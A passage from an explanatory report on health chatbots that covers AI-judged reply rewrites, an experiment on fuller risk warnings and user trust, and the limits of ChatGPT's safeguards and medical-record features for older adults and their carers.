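Two AI judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, also scored the 262 replies before and after they were rewritten. On a five-point scale, the average for helpful guidance rose from 3.65 to 4.09 and the average for useful information from 3.54 to 3.93. These gains are modest, and no doctors or teenagers scored the replies. The scoring also didn't cover whether the rewrites contained essential medical facts, such as the deadline for emergency contraception.

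### Do better warnings help?

Another alternative to restriction is to give people better warnings. Chatbots generally carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes", which applies to every answer and so doesn't help people judge any particular one. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared that line with a much fuller warning in an experiment with 500 American adults, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*.

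Researchers randomly assigned 116 people to see only the usual notice. The other 384 first went through cards that each described one risk, gave an example of it in a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the answer. Some people got cards about AI risks in general and others got cards specific to health, and about half also learned how language models produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

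The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific cards reduced it more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise made no clear difference. After seeing the cards, people leaned more towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for managing a condition such as arthritis. They still preferred a chatbot for company when lonely, which is a problem for campaigners who worry most about companion chatbots.

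On average, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.97 with the usual notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence did rise among people who already understood AI fairly well, and it fell among those who don't enjoy thinking hard.

Lower trust is an improvement only if people were trusting too much, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone got better at spotting a bad answer. A person who distrusts every answer may ignore good advice to go to hospital. Participants were also paid for their attention, whereas someone with a rash at midnight will probably tap quickly past a set of cards.

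The paper cites a pooled analysis of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages worked better when they also explained what to do about the danger. For a chatbot, that might mean replacing a general warning about errors with "Check this with a pharmacist if you take blood thinners". The paper's own experiment included nobody under 18 and only 24 people aged 65 or over, so it can't show whether such a warning would work for teenagers or older adults.

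### What older adults get

ChatGPT's age system distinguishes only between users under 18 and adults. OpenAI describes no protections that start at 65, so a 78-year-old gets the same defaults as a 30-year-old.

For adults, the closest thing to a parental alert is Trusted Contact, an optional feature. The user picks one person, whom OpenAI can notify if ChatGPT identifies a serious concern about suicide. Because the user chooses, the feature respects an adult's independence, which an automatic alert to a son or daughter wouldn't. But it covers only suicide, so it wouldn't have alerted anyone when Joe Riley put off his cancer treatment, and it wouldn't help a man with early dementia who asks twice whether to take the same tablet.

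The health feature could do more for older adults than any age rule. OpenAI invites users who connect their medical records to confirm a list of their illnesses and current medicines. ChatGPT could then warn about a dangerous combination of medicines even if the person didn't think to mention them. But setup takes several steps, including signing in to a hospital's website, and people who take the most medicines may find it hardest. ChatGPT also doesn't always use the data. When it doesn't, OpenAI advises typing "@Health" into the message, but few 80-year-olds will know to do this.

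OpenAI intends the medical records connected to ChatGPT to be the user's own, which is another obstacle for family members who help with a parent's care. A daughter who manages her father's prescriptions has to open a separate account or upload his files to a separate project. If she does neither, ChatGPT may base its answers about him on her medical history instead of his.

BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT* mentions that OpenAI has worked with AARP on a course to help older adults spot scams. The article reports no results from the course, and a course on scams wouldn't teach people with kidney disease to mention it before asking about salt substitutes.

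A version of ChatGPT that guessed who was over 65 and changed its answers would probably annoy more people than it helped. It would also get many people's ages wrong, for the same reasons that age prediction gets adults' ages wrong now. The most useful protections don't require the company to know anyone's age. Asking what other medicines someone takes, for example, helps a 30-year-old on blood thinners as much as it helps an older adult.
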